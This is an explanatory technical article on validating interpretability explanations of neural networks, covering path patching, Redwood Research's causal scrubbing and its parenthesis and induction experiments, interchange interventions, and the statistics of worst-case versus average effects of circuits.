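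Denoising a late component also restores what earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, so denoising single components finds only the neuron, while noising finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings. Denoising also finds fewer connections than noising. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, recovers the answer in a corrupted run. In a clean run with everything else corrupted, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay intact.

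A test of the unexplained part noises everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient without clean information from the rest of the network, but it may not include everything the network uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose majority vote determines the output. With five components, a hypothesis that includes any three has an unexplained effect of zero, even though the other two have the same function.

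### The number of paths

Testing one hypothesis takes little compute because all unimportant paths share a replacement input, so the software can compute a repeated term such as f₀(x′) once and reuse it. Searching for the right hypothesis is harder because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP layer or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through 12 layers, even without distinguishing token positions or queries, keys and values. The same graph has only 11,611 edges.

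One remedy is to shrink the graph before the search. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) score each head by its weights and by how much its activations differ between clean and replacement prompts, then discard low-scoring heads. As a safeguard, they also keep any heads that a standard pruning method retains. This removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the computation needed for Wang-style path patching by 60% to 93%. Path patching was still needed because pruning alone found larger circuits at the same performance.

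Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, first reduce GPT-2 small to a circuit with an existing edge-pruning tool, then select paths only within that circuit. They object that path patching replaces the activation of one sender and so never isolates a whole path. The objection fits Wang and colleagues' procedure but applies less well to the tree, which gives every path its own input. They instead split an MLP layer's response into a part for each input and a correction for the interaction between inputs. In the toy network, f₁ returns 9 for the sum 2 + 1 but 4 and 1 for 2 and 1 separately, so the correction is 9 − 4 − 1 = 4.

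Other methods search the full graph but skip most of its paths. Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and extend a path backwards one component at a time, dropping it once its effect falls below a threshold. To score a path, they pass only the change along it. In the toy network, f₀ changes by 2, which changes f₁ from 9 to 25 and raises the output by 16, as in the table above. On the indirect object task, their search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. *MIB* measures the distance between circuit and model, where zero is perfect. On this measure, the version with replacement inputs scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for the deeper Qwen2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. They suspect that the search covered too little of the larger model.

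The threshold is also risky because it assumes that a full path contributes no more than the partial path it extends, which can fail if large opposite effects cancel within the partial path. Liu and colleagues found that such cancellation was common among the routes leaving single neurons in small image classifiers. Their search avoids the problem by computing, for each partial path, an upper limit on the contribution of any path that completes it, and always extending the partial path with the highest limit. When a complete path ranks highest, no remaining path can contribute more. In a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the strongest 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths.

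Their measure of contribution adds up the effects of many small steps from a baseline input to the actual one, rather than resampling. Even so, it closely tracked the effect of patching in their classifier. The search may not stay fast in larger networks. For GPT-2 small at the level of single neurons, one matrix of derivatives between two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

Other methods avoid listing paths. *MINAR* (2026) scores edges and then assembles the best ones into complete routes from input to output, so its running time depends on the size of the graph and not on the number of paths. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLP layers with more interpretable units and holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on one prompt. Direct effects between units are then linear, and a single edge weight can sum over all the direct routes between them.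 Pruning the resulting graph typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Because attention is fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did. For an induction head, it therefore leaves out the query and the key, the two inputs for which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' first hypothesis scored worst.

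## Causal scrubbing and the test of a whole explanation

Path patching tests whether a route through a network matters, but not what information travels along it. Explanations usually cover both. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the duplicate token heads matter because they detect that a name has occurred before. Causal scrubbing tests both kinds of claim by making every activation swap that an explanation permits, all at once, and measuring how well the network still performs. Miller and colleagues illustrate a claim about information with a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation with the one from any other even input should leave the output unchanged.

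### A hypothesis as two graphs and a map

Redwood Research starts from a behaviour that someone can measure as an average over a dataset. Usually this is the network's loss, so every input in the dataset includes its correct label. A hypothesis about the behaviour is a triple (G, I, c):

- **G** is a computational graph of the network, including the step that computes the loss. It must give the same result as the original network on every input in the dataset.
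- **I** is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- **c** is a map that assigns each node of I to its own node in G. It sends input to input and output to output, and wherever I has an edge, G must have the corresponding edge.

The nodes of G that have no counterpart in I are the unexplained part.

The map does not specify how the network encodes a feature. If a node of I computes "the first number exceeds 3" and c assigns it to an attention head, the hypothesis leaves open which numbers in the head's activation mean "yes". The testable implication is that two inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable for that head. Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, but too weak to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

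Researchers can rewrite G in any way that computes the same function, which lets them make claims about pieces smaller than a head. For instance, someone who thinks that only one direction in an activation matters can split the activation into the part along that direction and the remainder, and leave the remainder unexplained. Someone with a formula for a head's output can split the output into the formula's prediction and an error term. But the same freedom allows rewrites that explain nothing, such as replacing the whole network with a lookup table. Redwood Research accepts this because the method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening. However, in a November 2022 draft of the proposal, titled *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite one of the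 biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

### The two permitted swaps

The published example is a network that takes three numbers and a label, (z₁, z₂, z₃, y). Components A, B and C each read all three numbers, component D combines their activations, and a final step computes the loss by comparing D with the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether z₁ exceeds 3, B represents whether z₂ exceeds 3, and D represents whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, C and z₃ are unimportant.

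An important activation can be replaced with the same component's activation on any input that agrees on the claimed feature. For example, the first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True), so A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. D's activation can also be swapped, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places. B's activation can't be swapped alone, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input.

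An unimportant activation may come from any input. This applies to C everywhere, to z₂ and z₃ where they enter A, and to z₁ and z₃ where they enter B. With the tree rewriting used in path patching, A and B may therefore receive different values of the same number.

### One run of the algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. Each important node has a reference input, which fixes the feature value that the node's activation should represent. For each important parent of the node, the algorithm draws a new input at random from those that give the parent's feature the same value as the reference does. This new input becomes the parent's reference, and the procedure repeats. The node's unimportant parents all take their activations from a single input drawn at random without this restriction.

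The table below shows one run. The first two inputs come from Redwood Research, and the others are illustrative. The table leaves out every label except the first input's, True, which the run keeps.

| Value needed | Requirement | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | (5, 6, 7) |
| D | z₁ or z₂ exceeds 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | z₁ exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (6, 2, 1) |
| B | z₂ does not exceed 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 9) |
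| C | None | (2, 1, 5) |
| z₁ for A | z₁ is 6, as in (6, 2, 1) | (6, 7, 2) |
| z₂ and z₃ for A | None | (0, 9, 3) |
| z₂ for B | z₂ is 3, as in (1, 3, 9) | (4, 3, 0) |
| z₁ and z₃ for B | None | (7, 5, 8) |

A therefore runs on (6, 9, 3), B on (7, 3, 8) and C on (2, 1, 5). D combines the three activations, and the last step compares the result with the label True. If the hypothesis is right, A indicates that its number exceeds 3, B indicates that its number does not, and D still gives the correct answer.

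The original input, (5, 6, 7), contributes only its label. Its second number exceeded 3, but B now receives a 3. The hypothesis permits this change because D supposedly represents only whether at least one number exceeds 3. If D instead counted how many of the two numbers exceed 3, and the network became more confident as the count rose, the count would have dropped from two to one in this run and the loss would have changed. Swapping one activation at a time, always for another with the same feature value, would never have produced this combination.

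An experimenter repeats the procedure many times and compares the average loss with the original network's average.

Path patching uses the same replacement input for all unimportant paths, but causal scrubbing samples a new one for each important node. Redwood Research does not sample a separate input for each unimportant activation because the test would then depend on an arbitrary choice between representing an attention layer as one node and representing each head as its own node. Sampling more inputs independently also amounts to a stronger hypothesis, because it permits more swaps.

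The algorithm has practical limits. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. It also needs inputs whose feature values match exactly. If a feature is the presence of a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular surname at three others, a large collection of web text may contain only one example, so the algorithm has no other input to swap in. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because the algorithm will not swap activations whose feature values are close but not equal. Redwood Research experimented with a version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, but said this version still had unresolved conceptual problems.

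### The most random inputs that the hypothesis allows

Redwood Research proved that each input drawn for an important node has the same distribution as the dataset. This is true of the first draw by definition, and it remains true afterwards because replacing a random input with another random input from the same group does not change how often each input occurs. The features entering each node of the interpretation therefore occur in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as they do on ordinary data.

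Many distributions over the copies of the input satisfy this condition. Causal scrubbing draws from the *maximum entropy* distribution, meaning the most random one, so the copies are unrelated except where the condition requires a relationship.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are always equal in the dataset and take each value from 0 to 7 equally often, so the data contain eight pairs, from (0, 0) to (7, 7). Under scrubbing, the value of z₁ that enters A and the value of z₂ that enters B are equally likely to form any of 32 pairs, 16 in which both numbers exceed 3 and 16 in which neither does. The other 32 pairs never occur, because A's and B's features always agree in the data. A network that relied on z₁ and z₂ being equal would probably do worse under scrubbing, even if nobody had thought to test for that. This is the main advantage over ablations designed by hand, where the researcher has to think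 of each relationship worth breaking.

### Loss recovered

To turn the average loss into a score, Redwood Research compares it with two reference points:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

A scrubbed network scores 100% if its loss matches the original loss, which is that of the intact network. It scores 0% if its loss matches the shuffled loss, which is calculated by comparing the network's outputs with labels from other inputs. The trivial hypothesis that everything in the network matters scores 100% because no swap it allows can change anything, while the trivial hypothesis that nothing matters scores 0% because it allows even the final output to come from another input.

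The score exceeds 100% when the scrubbed network has a lower loss than the original. As with the logit difference recovered, this can happen if the hypothesis leaves out components that push against the right answer. The score is negative when the scrubbed network's loss is higher than it would be with shuffled labels, which can happen if the swaps make the network confidently wrong more often than chance would. Redwood Research says the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and describes it as an aid for comparing losses.

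Shuffled labels are also a generous baseline. A confident network scores far worse against shuffled labels than a network that has learned nothing and guesses cautiously. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. This choice has a large effect on the scores in the first application.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first tested a transformer with three layers of two heads each. It classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It was right on 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

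A string is balanced if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, counting from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier work on the network had suggested how it checks these two conditions. Head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string, and the MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no features. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then indicate whether the string meets the first condition and begins with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 indicates whether the second condition holds at every position.

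The researchers formalised this account in stages, ran 2,000 scrubbed examples for each, and obtained these results:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the two tests | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the source of heads 1.0 and 2.0's information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same as the first, with the source of head 2.1's information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
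| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which give each slight inaccuracy more chances to lower the score. The full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Head 2.1 is affected most because it checks for a failure at any position. If each of 40 independently drawn positions had a 2% chance of wrongly signalling a failure, 55% of balanced strings would trigger at least one false alarm. When the researchers first split this head's input by position, the score was only 77%, and the scrubbed network classified most strings as unbalanced. The score rose to 84% once they accounted for head 0.0 also attending a little to earlier positions.

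Another experiment tested the specific claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0's activation at the first parenthesis. When that activation came from an unrelated string, the score was still 84%, compared with 88% when the string had to agree on the relevant test. The claim has some support, but most of the 88% does not depend on it.

The baseline inflates all these figures. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% on the loss-recovered scale. The second hypothesis in the table barely beats this program, and the last two do worse.

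The scrubbed network still contains information about the answer. With all the claims included, it is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it remains very confident when it is wrong, and adjusting its confidence would probably improve the loss considerably. Even so, a score of 72% does not mean the researchers explained 72% of how the network works.

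### Induction heads in a two-layer model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the second application, which used a language model with the same layout as the one in the path patching study. The previous token head and the two induction heads were in the same places. The researchers selected texts ending in a token after which copying an earlier pattern tends to help, and measured the loss on the next token.

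In this experiment, 0% is the loss when both induction heads take their activations from another text. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model, so each percentage is the share of this 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovers. The same differences in loss would have been smaller percentages if 0% had been the loss with shuffled labels.

The first hypothesis was again the textbook mechanism, and it recovered only 35%. The researchers had asked some of the people who first described induction heads to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right. The next table gives the scores for each input tested alone and for all three together.

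| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds what first-layer heads contribute through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
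| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first two refinements are similar to those in the path patching study. They add the transformed copies of tokens that first-layer heads pass on and let the induction heads match more than one token.

The third refinement fixed a problem with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier occurrence of the current token. The positions of those occurrences differ between texts, so an attention pattern taken from another text covers the wrong positions. Leaving these heads and the previous token head intact raised the score to 91%, but only because the hypothesis no longer included claims about how these heads work.

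For that reason the researchers preferred the fourth hypothesis, despite its lower score. In the first layer, attending to an earlier copy of a token gives the same result as attending to the token itself, so they split the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus an error term. They took the error term from the other text. The 86% is better evidence of understanding than the 91%, because the hypothesis behind it claims more and was tested with more demanding swaps.

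The fifth refinement covers cases such as "I've", where the previous token head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and allowed swaps of the attention pattern only within each group. They called this classification "clearly somewhat wrong", but it raised the score by three points. The refined hypothesis was also the only induction hypothesis that used the method fully, by matching inputs on a feature. The others specified which connections matter but not what information the components represent, so they were close to ordinary path patching.

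### The dispute over what the scores mean

When Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, it expected the method to become a large part of its interpretability work. Buck Shlegeris, one of the proposal's eight authors, changed his mind within months. In a 2023 comment on the proposal, he wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" and said his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores.

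He said that a score of 95% would have inclined him to think an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were low enough that he considered the explanations only partially correct, and he had no good way to judge how useful a partial explanation is. He thought it plausible that they were good enough to use in AI alignment, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful.

The comment describes the scores for induction and the parenthesis checker as "numbers like 20% and 50%". The published figures are higher, at 35% to 91% for induction and 72% to 93% for the parenthesis checker. Shlegeris does not explain the discrepancy, but different scoring methods could produce it. If 0% were set at the performance of a program that always gives the same guess, the best hypothesis for the parenthesis checker would score 48% instead of 93%. The induction scores also fall when the researchers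 include every token instead of only those where induction tends to help. A reasonable change of baseline can halve a score, which supports his complaint.

He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same output. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to search for explanations, just as developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by how useful their answers are.

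In a later review, Shlegeris was more positive about the method but more negative about the field. He called loss recovered the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He also thought nothing much simpler would have worked, because giving a whole explanation a single score requires making all the swaps at once. But he thought the method's main contribution was negative. The tests showed that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described, and an attempt on the indirect object task gave mediocre results. Partly because of these findings, Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later, a decision he was glad of.

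Shlegeris said few others had taken up the method because it is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers were not very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful. He believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that was not a toy.

A reply to the review agreed that low scores had discouraged adoption but pointed to successful uses on small networks. The commenter had written a separate implementation to check an existing account of how a network performs modular arithmetic, and found that the account held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges, which asked contestants to work out what a network computes. Another commenter worried that the method might be too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit.

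The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from a low score than about the method itself. The successes all involve small networks with a narrow task, where a complete explanation is a realistic goal. They show that some explanations can pass the test, but they do not answer Shlegeris's doubts about larger models. The induction experiments suggest a more modest use for the test. The researchers used differences between scores on the same scale to decide where to look next, although they could not tell from any individual score when to stop.

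### Interchange interventions

A group at Stanford developed a similar test from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more detailed one. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum in a hidden activation called L3, and then adds the third. L3 should therefore represent 4 on the input [1, 3, 5] and 9 on [4, 5, 6]. An *interchange intervention* tests this by running the network on [1, 3, 5] but replacing L3's activation with the one from [4, 5, 6]. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 9 to 14. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

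Causal scrubbing would instead take L3's activation from an input such as [2, 2, 8], whose first two numbers also add up to 4, so the output should remain 9. It therefore uses only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, whereas the Stanford test checks predicted changes. When a commenter suggested adding swaps that should alter the behaviour, a member of the Redwood Research team said this might be a good idea, but the concern was that such swaps could push the network so far outside its normal range that even a correct explanation would fail.

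Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some explanations that the other rejects, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. Causal scrubbing is weaker if, for example, no two inputs in the dataset have the same sum for their first two numbers. It can then never replace L3's activation, so the claim about L3 goes untested, while an interchange intervention can still insert a different sum and check the result. Causal scrubbing can be stricter when one component feeds two others. It can send each of them an activation from a different input, while an interchange intervention on the original graph sends the same activation to both, so only causal scrubbing would reveal that the network depends on the two matching.

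The two approaches have since become more similar. Early interchange interventions replaced the activation for one part of the explanation at a time, but later versions replace several at once. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing among the methods that its theory unifies.

### Later uses of causal scrubbing

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, the most direct successor to causal scrubbing, which automates the search for circuits. The algorithm goes through the edges of a network and removes an edge if the resulting hypothesis is not much worse by the causal scrubbing criterion. It does not test what information each node represents, so each test is fast, although the number of edges can make the whole search slow. Its developers call causal scrubbing too slow to be practical for even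 moderately complicated hypotheses. They suggest using ACDC for a first, coarse search and causal scrubbing for a more detailed test of the results.

Surveys and textbook-style accounts continue to recommend the full method. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to check whether a proposed structure is sufficient to explain a network's behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. It also reports that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. Variance explained is a different measure from loss recovered, but with either one it is hard to decide what a partly successful explanation is worth.

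## Average effects and worst-case effects

The scores in the previous sections, including logit difference recovered and loss recovered, are averages over many inputs. A low average score is hard to interpret, and even a nearly perfect one doesn't show how badly the explanation fails on individual inputs. An average effect near zero can mean that the unexplained part never matters, or that it matters a great deal on rare inputs.

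### Three ways to measure the change

Take a clean input x and a replacement input x′. Let f(x) be a number that summarises the intact network's output, such as its loss or a logit difference, and let g(x, x′) be the same number when the unexplained part takes its activations from x′. The change for this pair is Δ = g(x, x′) − f(x). There are three ways to summarise the changes over all the pairs that an experimenter might draw:

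- **Difference between averages:** |E[Δ]|, the gap between the ablated network's average and the intact network's average.
- **Average change:** E[|Δ|], the mean size of the change, whatever its direction.
- **Largest change:** max |Δ|, the worst-case effect.

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so loss recovered depends on the first quantity. Path patching's average unexplained effect is the second. Neither method normally reports the third. The three always come in the same order:

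|E[Δ]| ≤ E[|Δ|] ≤ max |Δ|

The difference between averages cannot exceed the average change, because positive and negative changes offset each other only in the difference. The average change cannot exceed the largest change, because an average is never larger than the largest value in it. So if no pair changes the output by more than 0.1, the average change and the difference between averages are also at most 0.1.

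Resampling can change the loss on every pair without changing the average loss. If half of the pairs raise the loss by 1 and the other half lower it by 1, the difference between averages is 0, but the average size of the change is 1. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of incorrect hypotheses that pass for this reason. The average size of the change can also be small when the largest change is not. If one pair in 10,000 changes the output by 100 and the rest do nothing, the average is 0.01 and the largest is 100. If the change were ten times larger and ten times rarer, the average would still be 0.01.

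A bound on any of these quantities also applies only to what f measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if f is the loss, a path that only moves probability between incorrect tokens counts as unimportant, even if it completely reorders them. The largest change in loss could then be zero while the KL divergence is substantial.

The same choices come up whenever a simple model stands in for a complicated system. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask how closely a high-level causal model, such as the ideal gas law, matches a detailed one, such as the motions of all the molecules. Their basic measure is the largest disagreement across all permitted interventions and background conditions. If the conditions have known probabilities, they average over the conditions but still take the worst intervention. They also define a third measure, the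 probability that the disagreement reaches some threshold, for people who care only about serious errors. Geiger and colleagues' later theory of causal abstraction lets the researcher choose a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the expected value.

### What a small average guarantees

A small average change does limit how common large changes can be. Markov's inequality states that if a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some level c is at most its average divided by c:

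P(|Δ| ≥ c) ≤ E[|Δ|] / c

If the average change is 0.01, at most 1% of pairs change the output by 1 or more, and at most 0.1% change it by 10 or more. If more than 1% of pairs changed the output by at least 1, those pairs alone would push the average above 0.01.

This guarantee is a good reason to prefer the average change to the difference between averages, which has no comparable guarantee. That difference can be zero even when there is a large change on every pair.

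An average also limits the largest change if no pair is too rare. A pair that has probability q and changes the output by Δ contributes q|Δ| to the average, so |Δ| is at most the average divided by q. With 100 equally likely pairs and an average change of 0.01, no pair can change the output by more than 1. This bound is useless in practice for language models, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

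### A rare trigger

Suppose the unexplained part of a network adds 10 to the output on one input, the trigger, and nothing on any other. One in 100,000 inputs is the trigger, and the experimenter draws clean and replacement inputs independently.

Resampling changes the output only if exactly one of the two inputs is the trigger. With p = 0.00001, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or in about 2 pairs in 100,000. In these pairs, resampling lowers the output by 10 if the clean input is the trigger and raises it by 10 if the replacement input is. The two cases are equally likely, so the difference between the average outputs is exactly 0. The average absolute change is about 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0002, and the largest is 10.

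Markov's inequality holds with equality here. With an average of 0.0002, at most 0.002% of pairs can change the output by 10 or more, and exactly 0.002% do. But the inequality applies to the true average, and an experimenter has only an estimate from a sample. The chance that none of n independent pairs shows the trigger's effect is (1 − 0.00002)ⁿ.

| Independent random pairs | Chance of never seeing the effect |
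|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 14% |
| 150,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion |

An experimenter who tests 10,000 pairs will therefore usually measure an average change of exactly 0, and would need to test about 150,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect even once. Finding no change in 10,000 pairs is still some evidence that the unexplained part rarely matters, because that result would have less than a 5% chance if more than about 3 in every 10,000 pairs changed the output at all. However, the changes that do occur could still be of any size.

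Random sampling has the same weakness for estimating how often a network does something rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton note that when an event is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no examples of it. The sample then cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They tested alternatives to random sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a chosen token would be the network's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they established by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs.

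The best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then weights each input to correct for the difference. In the trigger example, an experimenter could draw the trigger as the clean input half the time instead of once in 100,000 and multiply each such result by 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. A few hundred draws would then give a good estimate. However, the experimenter has to know which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that if inputs that produce the event are hard to find, importance sampling will probably fail too. They also tried fitting a probability distribution to the network's activations or logits and extrapolating into its tail, which does not require finding any examples of the event. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

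*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the problem into stages by writing the small probability as a product of larger ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁵ might consist of five successive thresholds, each passed by one in ten of the inputs that passed the one before. Both studies concern the outputs of intact networks. The same methods could in principle estimate how often resampling changes a network's output by more than a given amount, using pairs of inputs instead of single inputs.

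Sampling more pairs does not help if the inputs that trigger a component's effect never occur in the sampled distribution. Circuit studies are exposed to this problem because they usually generate prompts from a few templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher looked for a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. A researcher who sampled from only one group could therefore miss the other group's circuit, no matter how many prompts they used.

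Inputs that are rare during testing may also become common later. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to make a language model produce outputs its developers tried to prevent. A probability of one in 100,000 under the test distribution is a poor guide to how often such a prompt will occur once people are looking for it.

### The tail for three published circuits

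*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was the first systematic study of the worst cases. For three published circuits, it measured the KL divergence between the full network and the network with everything outside the circuit resampled. One was the circuit for indirect objects. The *docstring* circuit belongs to a small attention-only model that reads a Python function with partly written documentation and has to name the parameter the documentation should describe next. The *greater-than* circuit belongs to GPT-2 small, which has to complete sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

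For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and ran all one million combinations. In the main experiment, any replacement prompt could go with any clean prompt. They then repeated the test with matched pairs, as in the original studies. In the indirect object task, for example, matched prompts mention the same place and object and differ only in the names. The table gives the KL divergences for both versions.

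| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: 99th percentile | Any pair: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full network is certain of the right name, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of 0.6%. With unrestricted pairs, the indirect object circuit is therefore already a poor match on average. The matched version comes closer to having a good average but a bad worst case. Its mean of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of 55%, and its maximum of 8.83 to about 0.015%. The worst pair is 15 standard deviations above the mean.

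The matched results also show how loose Markov's inequality can be. Given the mean of 0.59, the inequality implies that at most 24% of pairs have a divergence of 2.49 or more, but only 1% do.

The prompts that cause the worst failures look ordinary. The largest divergence, 14.64, came from "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with replacement activations from a sentence in which Daniel gives someone a drink in a garden. The full network gave "Tiffany" a high probability, while the circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel". A divergence that large implies that the circuit gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million. In each of the ten worst cases listed for matched pairs, the circuit's top prediction was instead the person giving the object, which is the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent.

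Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the sentence is romantic. When they grouped all the prompts by object, the highest divergences for these two objects were especially large, which supported the pattern. The explanation is a guess, because nobody identified the components responsible. Six of the ten worst unrestricted pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six share one clean prompt, about Erica and Justin. The other four pairs mention a basketball. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit's behaviour with any other gift is untested.

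In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt. Information about parameter names must therefore reach the output through components that the circuit leaves out. The researchers looked for a general rule predicting the failures in this task but could not confirm one.

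The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full network's. The researchers also offer a simple explanation for which pairs have the highest divergence. After 1694, only the five numbers from 95 to 99 are correct, while the replacement prompts always use a year ending in 01, after which the 98 numbers from 02 to 99 are correct. If the full network spread its probability evenly over 5 numbers and the circuit over 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The observed maximum is 5.31, so this explains which pairs are worst but not the full size of the divergence.

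### Bounding a percentile

A sample maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because an unsampled pair could have a larger divergence. The researchers therefore also show how to put an upper bound on a percentile, such as the 99th, which 99% of pairs do not exceed. They draw n independent pairs, sort the divergences, and take a value slightly above the percentile of interest as a safety margin.

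With 1,049 pairs and a margin of half a percentage point, this value is the sixth largest divergence in the sample. About ten of the pairs should lie above the true 99th percentile. The sixth largest value falls below that percentile only if five or fewer pairs lie above it, which has a probability of about 5%. The experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of all pairs have a larger divergence than this value. In general, the confidence is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate p is less than (p + ε)n, where p is the percentile and ε is the margin, both written as fractions.

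This works for any network and any distribution of divergences, and it takes few pairs. Raising the confidence to 99% requires 1,736 pairs. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 31,236.

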